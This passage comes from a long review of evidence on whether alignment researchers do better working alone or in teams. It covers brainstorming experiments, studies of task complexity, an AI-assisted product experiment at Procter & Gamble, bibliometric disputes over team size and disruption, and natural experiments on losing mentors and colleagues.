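Fear of judgement also reduced the number of ideas. When 36 students brainstormed alone, those who expected judges or classmates to evaluate them had about 26 ideas per topic, and the rest had about 47. But in a third experiment, with 64 students, the threat of evaluation explained little of the difference between groups and individuals.

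The fourth experiment tested production blocking directly. Diehl and Stroebe put some of their 60 students in separate rooms with microphones and a row of lights that showed who was talking. In two conditions, students could speak only when nobody else was speaking.

| How the four people worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns and hearing each other | 38 |
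| In separate rooms, taking turns but hearing nothing | 46 |
| In separate rooms with the lights on, speaking freely | 103 |
| Alone, speaking freely | 106 |

Having to take turns roughly halved the number of ideas, whether or not people could hear each other. Each condition had only three sets of four students, but the difference is very large and agrees with the earlier experiments. Diehl and Stroebe weren't sure why taking turns had this effect. People may be able to hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, or they may relax when someone else is talking. Lack of time was not the reason, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups.

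*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the results of earlier studies and found that brainstorming groups produced fewer and worse ideas than the same number of people working alone with their ideas pooled ("nominal groups"). The loss was greater in larger groups, and greater when people spoke their ideas aloud than when they wrote them down.

This is probably the best-established result against groups, but it has little bearing on research teams. Three colleagues who share an agenda may spend only a few hours a week in meetings and the rest at their own desks, where they don't block each other. The result gives them a good reason to write down their ideas before a meeting, but little reason to resign and apply for individual grants.

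The weaker effects, free riding and fear of judgement, might matter more in research than they did in Tübingen. Diehl and Stroebe note that free riding is tempting when a task takes a lot of effort, and a year of tedious experiments takes far more effort than suggesting ideas for 15 minutes. Researchers who work alone are still judged if they need a funder to renew their grant in six months.

### The quality of the best idea

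A funder who practises hits-based giving cares more about the quality of the best ideas than about the number of ideas. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, similarly say that most organisations that want to innovate would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 100 merely good ones. They argue that the quality of the best idea a group selects depends on the number of ideas it has, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and whether the group can tell which ones are good.

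They tested this on 44 students from a product design course, who worked in groups of four. Every student took part in two sessions. In one, the group spent 30 minutes together thinking up new products for students. In the other, they spent 10 minutes alone and then 20 minutes together. After each session the group had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas. A panel of 41 business students then rated the commercial value of the 443 ideas, and 88 potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

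Groups whose members started alone had about three times as many ideas as groups that worked together from the start. Their ideas were also better on average, by 0.25 points out of 10 for commercial value and 0.35 for the customers' ratings. Girotra and colleagues estimate that a gap of this size can be the difference between first and thirtieth place among 100 ideas. The gap in quality was larger for each group's top five ideas. Ideas that built on the previous one, a practice Osborn had encouraged, were worse on average.

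This experiment supports working alone for a period and then discussing ideas with others. It doesn't show that lone workers have better ideas than groups, because nobody in it worked alone throughout. A grant-funded researcher with good collaborators can work this way, and so can an employee whose manager leaves the mornings free. People who are never alone are at a disadvantage, and perhaps so are those who never discuss their ideas with others.

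The groups were bad at recognising their best ideas under both arrangements. The correlation between a group's own ranking and the panels' ratings was below 0.2 (1 would be perfect agreement), although it was higher for groups whose members had started alone. Rankings that individuals made before any discussion predicted the panels' ratings better than rankings that groups agreed on. This is worrying for alignment, where no panel of customers can judge afterwards which idea was best. A team that drops two of its three ideas after a discussion may well drop the best one.

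In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, Girotra said that groups that worked together throughout had much more variable results, and that "for the very best idea, you need to have a pure brainstorming group". The research paper, however, found no strong evidence of a difference in variability, and its results for the top five ideas favour starting alone. The magazine article may describe an earlier analysis. With only eleven groups, the single best idea depends a lot on luck, so we can't really tell from this experiment which arrangement is more likely to produce something exceptional.

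### Harder tasks and answers that people can check

Thinking up a product takes little coordination. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) used a puzzle with interacting parts, in which people assign students to rooms. Each student values each room differently, and there are rules, such as that two particular students may not share. An easy puzzle might have six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one might have 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

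First, 1,200 people solved puzzles alone so that the researchers could measure their skill. Of these, 828 came back for a second round and were randomly assigned to work alone or in a group of three with a text chat. The final comparison covers 196 groups and 234 individuals, who had up to ten minutes for each of five puzzles. To compare them fairly, Almaatouq and colleagues drew sets of three individuals and picked one person from each set, either at random or for having the best score, the fastest time or the highest efficiency in the first round.

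Groups scored slightly higher than the randomly picked individual, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and slightly lower than the best scorer, by about 0.08. The comparison on speed depended more on the puzzle's difficulty. On the hardest puzzle, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and scored more per minute than any of the individuals picked for comparison. On the easiest, the individuals picked for their skill scored far more per minute than groups did.

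The researchers recorded the time of every move and found that groups kept exploring after they had found their best solution, then took longer to agree to submit one. These delays slowed groups by about the same amount on easy and hard puzzles, but groups found the best solution sooner only on the hard ones. Groups also submitted something worse than their best solution 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the best scorers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest giving one member the power to decide when the group is finished.

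Score per minute measures clock time, but each group has three people working. A group that takes as long as the fastest individual uses three times as much labour, and the other two people could have been solving other puzzles. Taylor and Faust found the same pattern in 1952 with the game Twenty Questions, where groups finished in less clock time but used more total minutes of work. For alignment, the choice between these measures depends on how urgent the problem is. Someone who thinks, as Ngo did, that powerful AI may arrive soon could reasonably pay three salaries to get an answer sooner, while someone who expects the field to have decades would care more about total labour.

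The room puzzle is also just one task. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) tested 20, including anagrams, typing, moral reasoning and writing advertisements, each at three levels of difficulty. It assigned 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best of an equal number of people working alone in only 26%. Compared with that best individual, groups ranged from three times worse to 60% better.

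Groups again did better than the average individual on harder room puzzles, but in a game of Whac-a-Mole they did relatively worse as the difficulty rose.

The 93% and the 26% are relevant to different parts of the dispute about alignment research. A typical newcomer is more like the randomly chosen individual, and would have done better in a group on most of these tasks. This is roughly what Gleave and Hobbhahn would expect, although part of the advantage comes from the chance that a group includes someone better than the newcomer. People who defend independent research usually have the strongest researchers in mind, and in these experiments a group often didn't help the strongest individuals, or hindered them.

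The best predictor of how well groups did was whether a task had an answer that people could show to be correct. Groups were good at building words from letters, where anyone can see whether a word is valid. They were worse at writing advertisements, a similarly creative task in which nobody can be sure what will work. In general, groups did worse when it was uncertain whether a solution would succeed. Hu, the lead author, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect groups to be best at ambiguous problems because they pool different perspectives, but that pooling them is very inefficient and can end in conflict.

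If the pattern holds for research, groups should help most with the kind of work that Ngo recommends to newcomers, where experiments quickly show who is right, and least with tsvibt's "illegible" problems, where people can't agree on what a solution would look like. Both would then be partly right. But the evidence for the pattern is weak, because Hu and colleagues didn't vary one feature of a task at a time, and 20 tasks can differ in many ways. Colleagues might instead be more useful when mistakes are hard to see, because a person working alone could go on making them for years.

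*The Task Space* uses an easier test for groups on creative tasks than the older brainstorming experiments did, which is the main reason their results seem to contradict each other. In one task, groups had to think of ways to sort food into categories, and they produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Diehl and Stroebe would have compared them with the pooled ideas of three or six individuals, and a group of three that produces 1.6 times as many ideas as one person may well lose that comparison.

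### One person with AI against a pair

A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble comes closer to professional work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported on 776 employees, and the version published in June 2026 covers 791. The employees spent a working day on real problems from their own business units and proposed new products. The best proposals would go to the heads of those units, which gave the employees a reason to try hard.

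The experiment randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Independent evaluators rated proposals from individuals with AI about as highly as those from pairs without it.

The AI also seems to have replaced some of the partner's expertise. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With it, both groups made more balanced proposals. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions. AI improved people's initial ideas but did little to help them choose between those ideas. The students in Girotra's experiment also had difficulty choosing.

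This experiment mainly compares one person with two people. It doesn't compare a pair with a nominal group, in which two people would each write a proposal and submit the better one. The benefit of having a partner may therefore be smaller than it looks, and matching a pair may be less of an achievement.

However, the experiment used older AI models. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Cybernetic Teammate* that it ran the summer before the working paper, which means 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so a person working alone today probably gets more out of AI than these employees did. But pairs can use the better models too. Whether AI narrows the gap between alignment researchers on small grants and those in teams also depends on who can afford to run it.

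### From an afternoon to several years

None of the people in these experiments were doing research. They worked for between a few minutes and a day on a question that somebody else had chosen. A 15-minute session is too short for a project to go wrong slowly, as one does in Hobbhahn's story of a typical grant. It also can't show how four months without a colleague affects someone's motivation, or how much they learn from a mentor. These are Gleave and Ngo's main reasons for preferring organisations, and the experiments don't test them.

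Random assignment is still a great advantage because it lets researchers isolate a mechanism, such as having to take turns, and measure its effect on people who didn't choose how they worked. But the results may not apply to someone who dislikes meetings and has wanted for years to work on one question, since working alone could be bad for most people and still be good for the few who would choose it.

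The groups were also new. In the room puzzle, three people with no leader had ten minutes to work out how to cooperate, and much of their loss came from having to reach agreement. Colleagues who have worked together for two years know who is good at what and whose doubts to take seriously, though they may also have fallen out. *Missing Team Dynamics* (2025), a review of research on work teams, concludes that empirical studies have for many years lagged behind theories of how teams change over time. Benda, Kramer and colleagues (2026) divide the life of a science team into four phases and argue that the team needs different things in each. They offer this as a framework for future studies to test. If it is right, an experiment that observes only a team's first ten minutes covers very little of what matters.

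Short tasks probably also understate the value of combining different skills. Most have to be simple enough for anyone to do after a few minutes of training, so everyone in a group can do much the same work. Research on large AI models may need an engineer and a theorist who would each take years to learn the other's job. The pairs at Procter & Gamble are the only groups in these experiments that researchers formed to combine two professions.

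In other ways, the experiments overstate how well people do when they work alone. A research assistant reads every idea from a nominal group, removes the duplicates and counts the rest. Independent alignment researchers have no such assistant, and some of their posts go unread. In Girotra's experiment, even the students who had the ideas judged them badly. If the twelve people in the earlier calculation all have different ideas, but readers have a 50% chance of overlooking each important result, the chance that the field gets at least one result it can use falls from 30.6% to 16.6%. That is almost exactly as far as it would fall if half of the twelve had duplicated the other half's ideas.

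## What publication and patent records show about team size

The experiments on groups all lasted a day or less. Publication and patent records cover projects that took months or years, on questions that the researchers mostly chose themselves. But nobody assigned these researchers to work alone or together, so the comparison is again subject to selection effects.

The records also measure only team size, not independence. Analysts count the names on each paper or patent, and treat someone as working alone if theirs is the only name. But a solo author usually has a university post and colleagues who read drafts, and someone on a personal grant may publish with three co-authors. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about people without an employer.

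### How teams came to dominate

In the best-known count, published in 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi compared works by one person with works by several, using 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million US patents. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors at the start of the period and 3.5 about 45 years later. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, the share rose from 19% to 57%.

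Team papers also received more citations, and their lead grew. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Teams can make more self-citations, but removing these reduced the lead only slightly. In the 1950s, the most-cited papers were more likely to come from solo authors, but by the end of the period, a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

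If citations identify the best work, this count is strong evidence that most of it doesn't come from people working alone. But citations measure attention, and four authors give more talks and know more people than one, so some of teams' lead in citations may come from publicity.

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) offers an explanation for the trend. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need each other because each can do less alone. Jones tested six predictions of this model on data about individual inventors, and the data were consistent with all six. The model would also explain why doctorates have become longer. Other things changed over the same decades, though, including the cost of communicating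 with distant colleagues and the customs about whose name goes on a paper.

If Jones is right, people working alone should do relatively well in a young field, where there is less to learn. That fits Wentworth's view that alignment lacks a paradigm. But Wentworth also wants independent researchers to have a broad technical education, and those who plan to run experiments have to learn a good deal of machine learning too. The amount to learn grows with the field, so a newcomer in 2026 probably has more to catch up on than Wentworth did.

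### Do lone inventors have more breakthroughs or more failures?

If Hobbhahn is right about how much independents' results vary, lone inventors should have both more failures and more great successes than teams. Earlier studies of inventors looked for this pattern in the variance, a single number for how widely results spread around their average. A high variance would mean that a greater chance of a breakthrough comes with a greater chance of failure.

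Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, object that this assumes both ends of the distribution widen or narrow together. Teamwork might instead have opposite effects at the two ends. Colleagues may prevent failures by talking each other out of bad ideas, and may produce more breakthroughs because they have more knowledge to combine. Singh and Fleming therefore estimated the effects at each end separately, using more than half a million patented inventions and the citations they received from later patents.

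One of their methods was quantile regression, which estimates how working alone changes the number of citations at a particular point in the ranking, such as the invention that does better than 10% of the others or the one that does better than 90%. An ordinary regression would estimate only the change in the average. If teamwork added the same number of citations to every invention, the quantile estimates would be equal at every point.

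People working alone had more very poor results and fewer breakthroughs than teams. This was especially true of inventors with no organisation behind them, who are the closest match to independent researchers in any of these records. Unlike the ten grantees in the earlier hypothetical example, these inventors had no extra breakthroughs to make up for their extra failures.

This comparison could make unaffiliated inventors look worse than they are, for two reasons. A company decides which inventions are worth the cost of a patent, so its weakest ideas may never enter the record, while a person working at home can patent an idea that nobody else believes in. Companies also have salespeople and lawyers who make their inventions better known. Neither reason easily explains the whole shortage of breakthroughs.

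Singh and Fleming also traced part of the teams' advantage to members' varied technical experience, which helped mainly to avoid failures. Another part came from members having worked with many people outside the team, which helped mainly with breakthroughs. An independent researcher can't easily acquire a second person's expertise, but can build up a circle of past collaborators.

Tian Heong Chan and two colleagues at the business school INSEAD studied more than a million US patents from 1985 to 2009, according to Emory Business' *Innovation* (2020). They defined a breakthrough as a patent in the top 5% of its product class by citations. Teams had more breakthroughs among inventions that serve a practical function. For designs, which cover the look of a product, lone inventors were just as likely to have one.

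Chan's explanation is that people can work separately on the parts of a computer but not on the shape of a bottle. The same pattern appeared among functional inventions, where lone inventors did relatively better on those whose parts all have to fit together closely, such as Karl Benz's two-stroke engine. Lone inventors also benefited more than teams did from past collaboration, and those with that experience could outperform teams on inventions that are hard to divide.

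Research questions probably differ in the same way. Testing 30 models on the same set of tasks is easy to divide between colleagues, but defining what it means for an AI system to have a goal may not be, because changing one part of the definition affects all the others. If so, Chan's results would favour teams for much of the experimental work in alignment, and a well-connected individual for some of the theory.

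### Correcting for headcount

Comparing team papers with solo papers is unfair in the same way as comparing a brainstorming group with one person, because four people who write one excellent paper together could perhaps have written four good ones working separately.

Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi's figures allow a rough correction for the number of authors. Team papers in science had 2.1 times as many citations as solo papers. If a typical team paper has four authors, that is about half as many citations per author. In mathematics, team papers had 67% more citations than solo papers, but the study's averages imply about 2.5 authors per team paper, so they had about a third fewer citations per author. On average, then, solo papers had more citations per author.

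However, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations, so a team of four was still about one and a half times as likely per author to produce one. This is the reverse of the usual claim that independent research does worse on average but produces more of the great successes.

Both calculations assume that every author did an equal share and that a paper with four authors took four times as much work as a paper with one. Neither assumption is likely to hold. The fourth author may have spent a week on the project while the first spent a year, in which case dividing by four understates the team's productivity.

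Michaël Bikard, Fiona Murray and Joshua Gans (2015) looked at people's yearly output, which partly avoids this problem. According to *Scientific Teamwork*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, they followed 661 MIT faculty scientists over three decades and examined when the scientists chose to collaborate. Collaboration was associated with higher-quality papers, but also with less output per person when credit for each paper was divided among its co-authors.

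People don't usually divide the credit for a joint paper. Two researchers might each be able to write two papers a year alone, or three a year between them if they collaborate. Collaborating would let each list three papers on a CV instead of two, which looks like a 50% improvement, but the field would get three papers from them instead of four. The collaboration is worthwhile for the field only if each joint paper is at least a third more valuable than a solo one. A funder who counts the papers on each applicant's CV would overlook the drop in total output and favour people from teams.

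The MIT study is limited because all 661 scientists had secure positions at a leading university, so even those who published alone had excellent colleagues. The scientists also chose which projects to collaborate on, and may have picked the most promising ones or those too hard for one person.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019) compared the same people's solo and joint work on a much larger scale, using 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored each person by the citations to all their work, adjusting for co-authors, and tested how well members' scores predicted their team's results. Teamwork had a substantial advantage over solo work, but the advantage shrank as the gap between members' scores grew, because the lower scores predicted a team's results better than the higher ones did.

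In most fields, a team's impact was close to the harmonic mean of its members' indices. For two people with scores a and b, this is 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the lower score. For scores of 10 and 2, the harmonic mean is about 3.3, while the ordinary average is 6.

To see what this means for a strong researcher, suppose that working as a pair adds 50%. (This number is invented.)

| Who works together | Expected impact of a joint paper | Expected impact of each person's solo paper |
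|---|---|---|
| Two people who score 10 | 15 | 10 and 10 |
| One who scores 10 and one who scores 2 | 5 | 10 and 2 |

The two equally matched researchers write a better paper together than either would alone, but their two solo papers would have a higher total. In the unequal pair, the weaker researcher gains a lot and the stronger one loses half. In Steiner's terms, writing a paper looks largely conjunctive.

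If alignment research is similar, Gleave's advice to newcomers and Wentworth's preference for independence are compatible. A newcomer gains from almost any experienced collaborator, but an exceptional researcher gains only from others who are nearly as good, and a small field may have very few of them interested in the same question. The stronger researcher may still want to help the weaker one, who learns something that the joint paper's citations don't measure.

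Comparing each researcher's solo papers with their team papers controls for stable differences in talent, but researchers still choose when to collaborate. A researcher may publish a minor idea alone because nobody else would find it worth their time.

### Small teams and the disruption index

A citation count can't distinguish a paper that opens a new line of work from one that improves an old line. Funk and Owen-Smith proposed a measure for this in 2017, the disruption index. It uses three groups of later papers:

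- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

and runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper and ignore what came before it. A low score means that they cite it together with its predecessors, so it seems to have developed existing ideas.

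For example, if six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite it along with one of its references, and four cite only the references, the paper's score is (6 − 2)/12, or 0.33, which is mildly disruptive.

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; final version in *Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to tens of millions of papers, patents and software projects. In all three domains, larger teams had slightly more citations and much lower disruption scores. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper, but they rarely wrote a very disruptive one.

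A low score isn't a sign of bad research. Wu and colleagues give the example of the experiment that created a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted decades earlier. The experiment won a share of a Nobel Prize, and later papers nearly always cite it alongside the earlier work.

The small teams' papers also drew on older and less popular work, which is close to what Wentworth advises, and took longer to attract attention. Some of the difference arises because small teams study different topics and have different members. But about two thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and controlled for topic.

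The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer science, which are the closest to alignment. This makes the result less useful for defending alignment grants. The result may simply be unreliable in these fields, because they publish mainly at conferences, which the data on papers left out. Much alignment research also appears at conferences or in online forums.

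Wu and colleagues also looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from large government agencies. Among these papers, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This may be because agencies prefer cautious proposals, because applicants expect this and write cautiously, or because teams feel bound to follow their plans once they are funded. LTFF grantees also had to describe their plans in advance. If writing proposals makes people more conventional, a short grant may take away some of the freedom that makes independence attractive.

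### The dispute over the index

Several researchers think the small teams' advantage is mostly an artefact of the formula. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, point out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers a typical paper's disruption score. Teams have grown over the same period, so large teams could appear less disruptive merely because more of their papers are recent. In their analysis, the link between team size and disruption was very small, and became positive for teams of eight or more.

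Suppose the invented paper had listed more references. One of the six papers that cited it alone also cites an added reference, and eight other papers cite the added references but not the invented paper. Its score falls by more than two thirds, although nobody's opinion of it has changed. Missing data have the opposite effect. If the database recorded none of its references, all eight papers that cite the invented paper would appear to cite it alone, and it would get the highest possible score.

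| Record of the same paper | N_F | N_B | N_R | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reference list | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Longer reference list | 5 | 3 | 12 | 0.10 |
| References missing from the database | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reproduced the positive effect of team size that Petersen's group had found, but attributed it to counting only citations from a paper's first five years, since work by small teams takes longer to attract citations. When they counted citations over ten years or more and kept the controls for reference lists and citation counts, larger teams were again less disruptive. They confirmed this on 676,831 papers from 2005, which gave opposite results when citations were counted over five years and over twenty.

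If they are right, a funder who judges a small team by its first few years of citations will underrate it. People who expect powerful AI soon may object that an idea nobody takes up for ten years comes too late to be useful. Lin and colleagues respond only to the concerns about citation inflation and the length of the window, so the problem of missing references remains.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran both sides' models on the same data to try to settle the matter. To avoid missing references, they used only papers whose full reference lists were in the database, which left 108,322 from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine. Wu's model gave a negative effect of team size, and Petersen's gave a tiny positive one. Of all 320 combinations of the choices on which the two sides differ, 69% gave a significant negative effect.

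They then kept only the combinations they thought they could defend, which compared authors with themselves, controlled for citation counts, and counted citations for at least ten years. In 58 of the 60 remaining models, small teams produced more disruptive work. But the average difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5% of a standard deviation, compared with about 30% between the median author and an author in the top tenth for disruption. On these figures, a funder who wants disruptive work should care far more about whom to fund than about how many people they work with.

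Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, used 47 million papers to confirm that larger teams cite more references and that disruption scores fall steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 entries. They then randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until every team size had reference lists of similar length. This reversed the pattern, so that larger teams scored higher. Because deleting references changes a paper's apparent predecessors, Huang and Xie treat this as a check on the disruption index and don't claim that it measures an effect of team size.

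They also propose a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results, so a long reference list doesn't lower the score. They tested it on lists of papers that experts had singled out, 1,469 in all, including Nobel Prize-winning work. For every list, the new index ranked a random paper from the list above a random ordinary paper at least 94% of the time. The old index did so between 26% and 79% of the time, depending on the list, and chance would be 50%. On the new index, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

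The new index may have its own bias, because it depends heavily on how many citations a paper has compared with its references. If a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 10, the paper scores between 0.80 and 0.91 against that reference, no matter how many of the 10 papers citing the reference also cite the paper. Prize-winning papers nearly always have many citations, so the index would tend to pick them out even if it measured little else. Team papers also have more citations, which could account for some of the rise from 0.19 to 0.25. Huang and Xie did rule out the length of the reference list as an explanation for the index's success.

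Huang and Xie also differ from Leibel and Bornmann in comparing papers by different people. When Leibel and Bornmann compared papers by the same author, their estimates shifted towards small teams, which suggests that people who join large teams tend to write more disruptive papers at any team size. Huang and Xie acknowledge that selection, resources or choice of topic could explain their result. Their comparison of Nobel-winning papers, which averaged 6.45 authors, with similar ordinary papers, which averaged 2.22, has the same weakness, because a leading laboratory attracts good researchers and also has more people to put on each paper.

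The claim that small teams are much more disruptive looks wrong, or at least too dependent on how disruption is calculated to guide a funder. The evidence for the opposite claim is newer and also has problems. Neither result is really about people without colleagues, since most solo authors in both data sets probably worked at universities.

### Hierarchy and distance

Teams of the same size can also work differently. Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors reported who did what for papers in four journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. They separated leading roles, such as designing the study and writing it up, from supporting ones, such as collecting data. They then calculated the share of each team in leading roles, and used patterns in authors' careers to estimate this share for another 16 million papers.

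Teams with few leaders produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers were cited more in the short term but had less influence in the long term. Leaders published more, while other members published less. In teams of the same size, the same person was more likely to produce disruptive work when more members shared the lead.

Part of this study's conclusion depends on the disputed index, and the roles in most of its papers are estimated. Still, it suggests that a junior researcher who joins a large group to carry out someone else's plan may gain supervision but lose output and influence. Two or three equals with a shared agenda would count as a flat team.

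Distance between teammates also seems to matter. Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place, in every field and period and at every team size. Distant colleagues tended to collaborate on the late, technical stages of a project and were less likely to come up with ideas and design the research together.

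Again, "breakthrough" means a high disruption score. Teams from several institutions may write longer reference lists, so part of the gap could come from how the score is calculated. Researchers may also seek a distant partner for a specific technical skill, and such projects could be less original to begin with. Most of the half-century also passed before cheap video calls were available.

Even so, the finding is a warning for independent alignment researchers, who often collaborate with people they know from online forums. A weekly video call may be enough to catch a bug or improve a draft, but it may not lead to many new ideas. But researchers don't need an employer to work in the same place. Two grantees who share a rented office would count as an on-site team, while an employee whose co-authors all live in other cities would be on a remote one.

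## Natural experiments on mentors, colleagues and funding terms

Publication records can't easily show whether good colleagues make people more productive, because productive people find good colleagues. Randomly assigning people to mentors for five years would solve this, but hardly anyone would agree to take part. Outside events sometimes have an effect similar to random assignment. Laws, sudden deaths and asbestos in a building have taken away researchers' colleagues, or given them new ones, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

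Economists call these events natural experiments, and usually study them by comparing changes rather than levels. In an invented example, 30% of doctoral students at one university publish their dissertations in a good journal, compared with 20% at another. After the first university loses its best professors, its share falls to 15%, while the other's falls to 18%. The first share fell by 15 points and the second by 2, so the estimated effect of losing the professors is a drop of 13 points. This estimate holds even if the first university had better students all along, as long as the two shares would otherwise have changed by the same number of points.

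### Doctoral students who lost their professors

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsions to study 690 people who received mathematics doctorates from German universities between 1923 and 1938.

German universities dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. Those dismissed were 18% of the professors but had produced 47% of the group's recent work, weighting each paper by its citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors and Berlin's main university lost five of 13, while many departments lost nobody.

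Waldinger scored each professor by the citations to their papers from 1925 to 1932, and each department by the average of its professors' scores. A department whose three professors score 1, 2 and 6 has an average of 3. Losing the best one lowers the average to 1.5, and losing the weakest raises it to 4. Both kinds of change happened, although the best departments suffered most. Waldinger estimated how students' results changed with department quality, using only the changes in quality that the dismissals caused. The effects below are for an increase in quality of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ.

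| Outcome for doctoral students | Average for all 690 | Effect of a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Received any citations in their career | 30% | +16 points |
| Citations over their career | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are very large, and the causal claim is fairly convincing. Most of the dismissed professors left Germany at once, so they could hardly have kept supervising their students unofficially. Before 1933, results in the affected departments followed the same trend as those elsewhere. Excluding Jewish students, who faced persecution themselves, didn't change the findings.

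However, the study measures the quality of a whole department, not the guidance of one mentor. A student in Göttingen might lose a supervisor, the best lectures in the country and a recommendation letter from a famous mathematician, all in the same year. Losing the letter could by itself explain some of the effect on who became a professor, though it is less likely to explain the effect on citations. The study also compares better departments with worse ones, and every student had a department, so it doesn't directly show how someone would do with no supervisor at all. But if a weak department did lasting damage to a student's career, having no department probably would too.

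Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi (2020) studied mentors using much more recent data on nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They compared the protégés of mentors who would later win a major prize with the protégés of mentors who had similar records and reputations but would not. The future prizewinners' protégés were more likely to win prizes themselves. The most successful protégés worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor.

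This is weaker evidence than Waldinger's, because matching can only remove differences that appear in the data. Two professors may have the same number of citations even though students know that one of them is better. The keenest students then choose that professor, and a prize committee recognizes the professor's same qualities ten years later. The protégés' success would partly reflect differences that existed before they had a mentor. The Nazi government, by contrast, didn't dismiss professors according to how promising their students were.

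The result about topics has a similar problem, since the ablest protégés may be the ones who leave their mentor's subject. If the advice itself does help, this suggests that mentors are valuable mostly for teaching students how to do research, and less for passing on an agenda. That would be consistent with both Ngo's view that newcomers should find the best mentor they can and tsvibt's view that mentors should let students choose their own problems.

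### Professors who lost the colleagues next door

The same law also affected the professors who stayed. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and asked whether they published less after losing colleagues in their own department. He found no evidence that they did, even when the colleagues they lost were extremely good.

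The comparison is strong. According to Yuki Onozuka's Japanese summary of the study (2012), universities dismissed between 13% and 18% of researchers in these subjects, including several Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half of their staff, while others at the same university lost nobody. Onozuka adds that researchers often didn't know whether a colleague had a Jewish grandparent, so before the Nazis' rise most of those dismissed had probably been treated like any other colleague rather than as outsiders.

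Losing colleagues who worked on similar subjects does not seem to have mattered either. In a working-paper version, Waldinger looked separately at specialisations, such as all the theoretical physicists in a department, and again found no effect.

So the loss of good professors badly hurt the students in a department, but had no visible effect on the other professors. The professors who stayed could have gained something that hid a loss, such as a dead rival's laboratory space or an easier promotion, and a finding of no effect can't rule out a small one. Still, if good research required excellent colleagues nearby, the harm should have been easy to see in a department that lost half of its staff.

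### Scientists whose co-authors died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines the effect of losing a co-author. It covers 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, and excludes another 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. It compares 5,267 of the stars' co-authors, all medical school faculty, with similar scientists whose own star co-author was still alive.

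After the death, the co-authors published about 8% less, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite the journal. Part of the drop is the papers they would have written with the star, but their work with other people also fell, by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear and never reversed, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

Most of these relationships were surprisingly slight. The typical co-author had written only one paper with the star, and on average nine years had passed since the last one. Azoulay and colleagues used such differences between co-authors to work out what exactly they had lost:

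- If the star had supplied skills that a team then lacked, close and recent collaborators should have suffered most. They did slightly worse than the others, but the difference could easily be chance.
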